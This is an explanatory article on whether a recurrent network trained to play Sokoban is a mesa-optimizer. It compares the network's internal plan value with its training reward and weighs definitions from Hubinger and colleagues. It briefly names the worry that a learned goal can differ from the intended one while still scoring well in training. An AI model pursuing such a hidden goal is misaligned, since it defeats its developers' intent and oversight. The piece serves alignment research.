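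The network can detect some conflicts between plans, as in Bush and colleagues' corridor levels, and thinking steps sometimes led it to place boxes in a workable order. The two-box level would be a harder test because the routes don't cross and the plans conflict only over where the agent has to stand.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a "concrete example" of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal. AI safety researchers worry about such systems because the learned goal can differ from the intended one and still produce good results in training.

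The argument for calling the network a mesa-optimizer is that it proposes routes, extends them using a learned model of Sokoban's moves, and selects between them using path activation as an internal value. Taufeeque and colleagues say this settles whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. They contrast the network with an earlier proposed example, transformers that do linear regression on the examples in their input, which they consider "hardly agentic".

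Unlike its training reward, the network's internal value does not include the penalty of 0.1 per step. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this difference benign.

Training rewarded speed more than the step penalty alone would, because it also discounted future rewards by 3% per step. Finishing a level in 36 moves instead of 30 reduces the discounted value of the 10-point completion reward by about 0.67, while the discounted penalties for the six extra steps subtract only about 0.22. Path activation does not appear to measure either effect.

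The network does track length elsewhere. Its estimate of future reward depends largely on how many steps remain, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably gets this information by counting active squares in the path channels. Probes given only each channel's average over the board explained 95% to 99.5% of the variation in the estimate. Training uses this estimate to adjust the weights, but there is no sign that the network uses it to choose between routes.

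This makes it hard to say what the network's goal is. The network may choose the 13-square route because its goal is to find any connected route, whatever the length. It could equally have the original goal and follow a rule of thumb that usually works on 10×10 boards, where a route that joins early is usually short. One preset level isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Another objection is that the Sokoban network may not count as an optimizer under a strict reading of the definition Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019, when they introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". They required a system to search through possible options for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. In the Sokoban network, activation serves as the plan, the signal that extends it and the value used to select it. The network also compares directions at a square, not complete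 solutions.

A looser definition includes the Sokoban network but also much simpler systems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post from the same research programme, calls its maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze. The post adds that this network's range of goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network is a better example because it coordinates several boxes and can revise its plans, but its goal is always to put boxes on targets.

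The label seems reasonable if it means that the network has learned a procedure for building and selecting plans. There is weaker evidence that this procedure serves a separate internal goal. Researchers could look for such a goal by editing the channels that mark targets so that they represent a target on an empty square. They could make the edit after the first tick and leave the picture of the board unchanged, so that the encoder would not start a path there by itself. If the network then grew a path back from that square and the agent pushed a box there, researchers could change the box's destination without altering the planning procedure.
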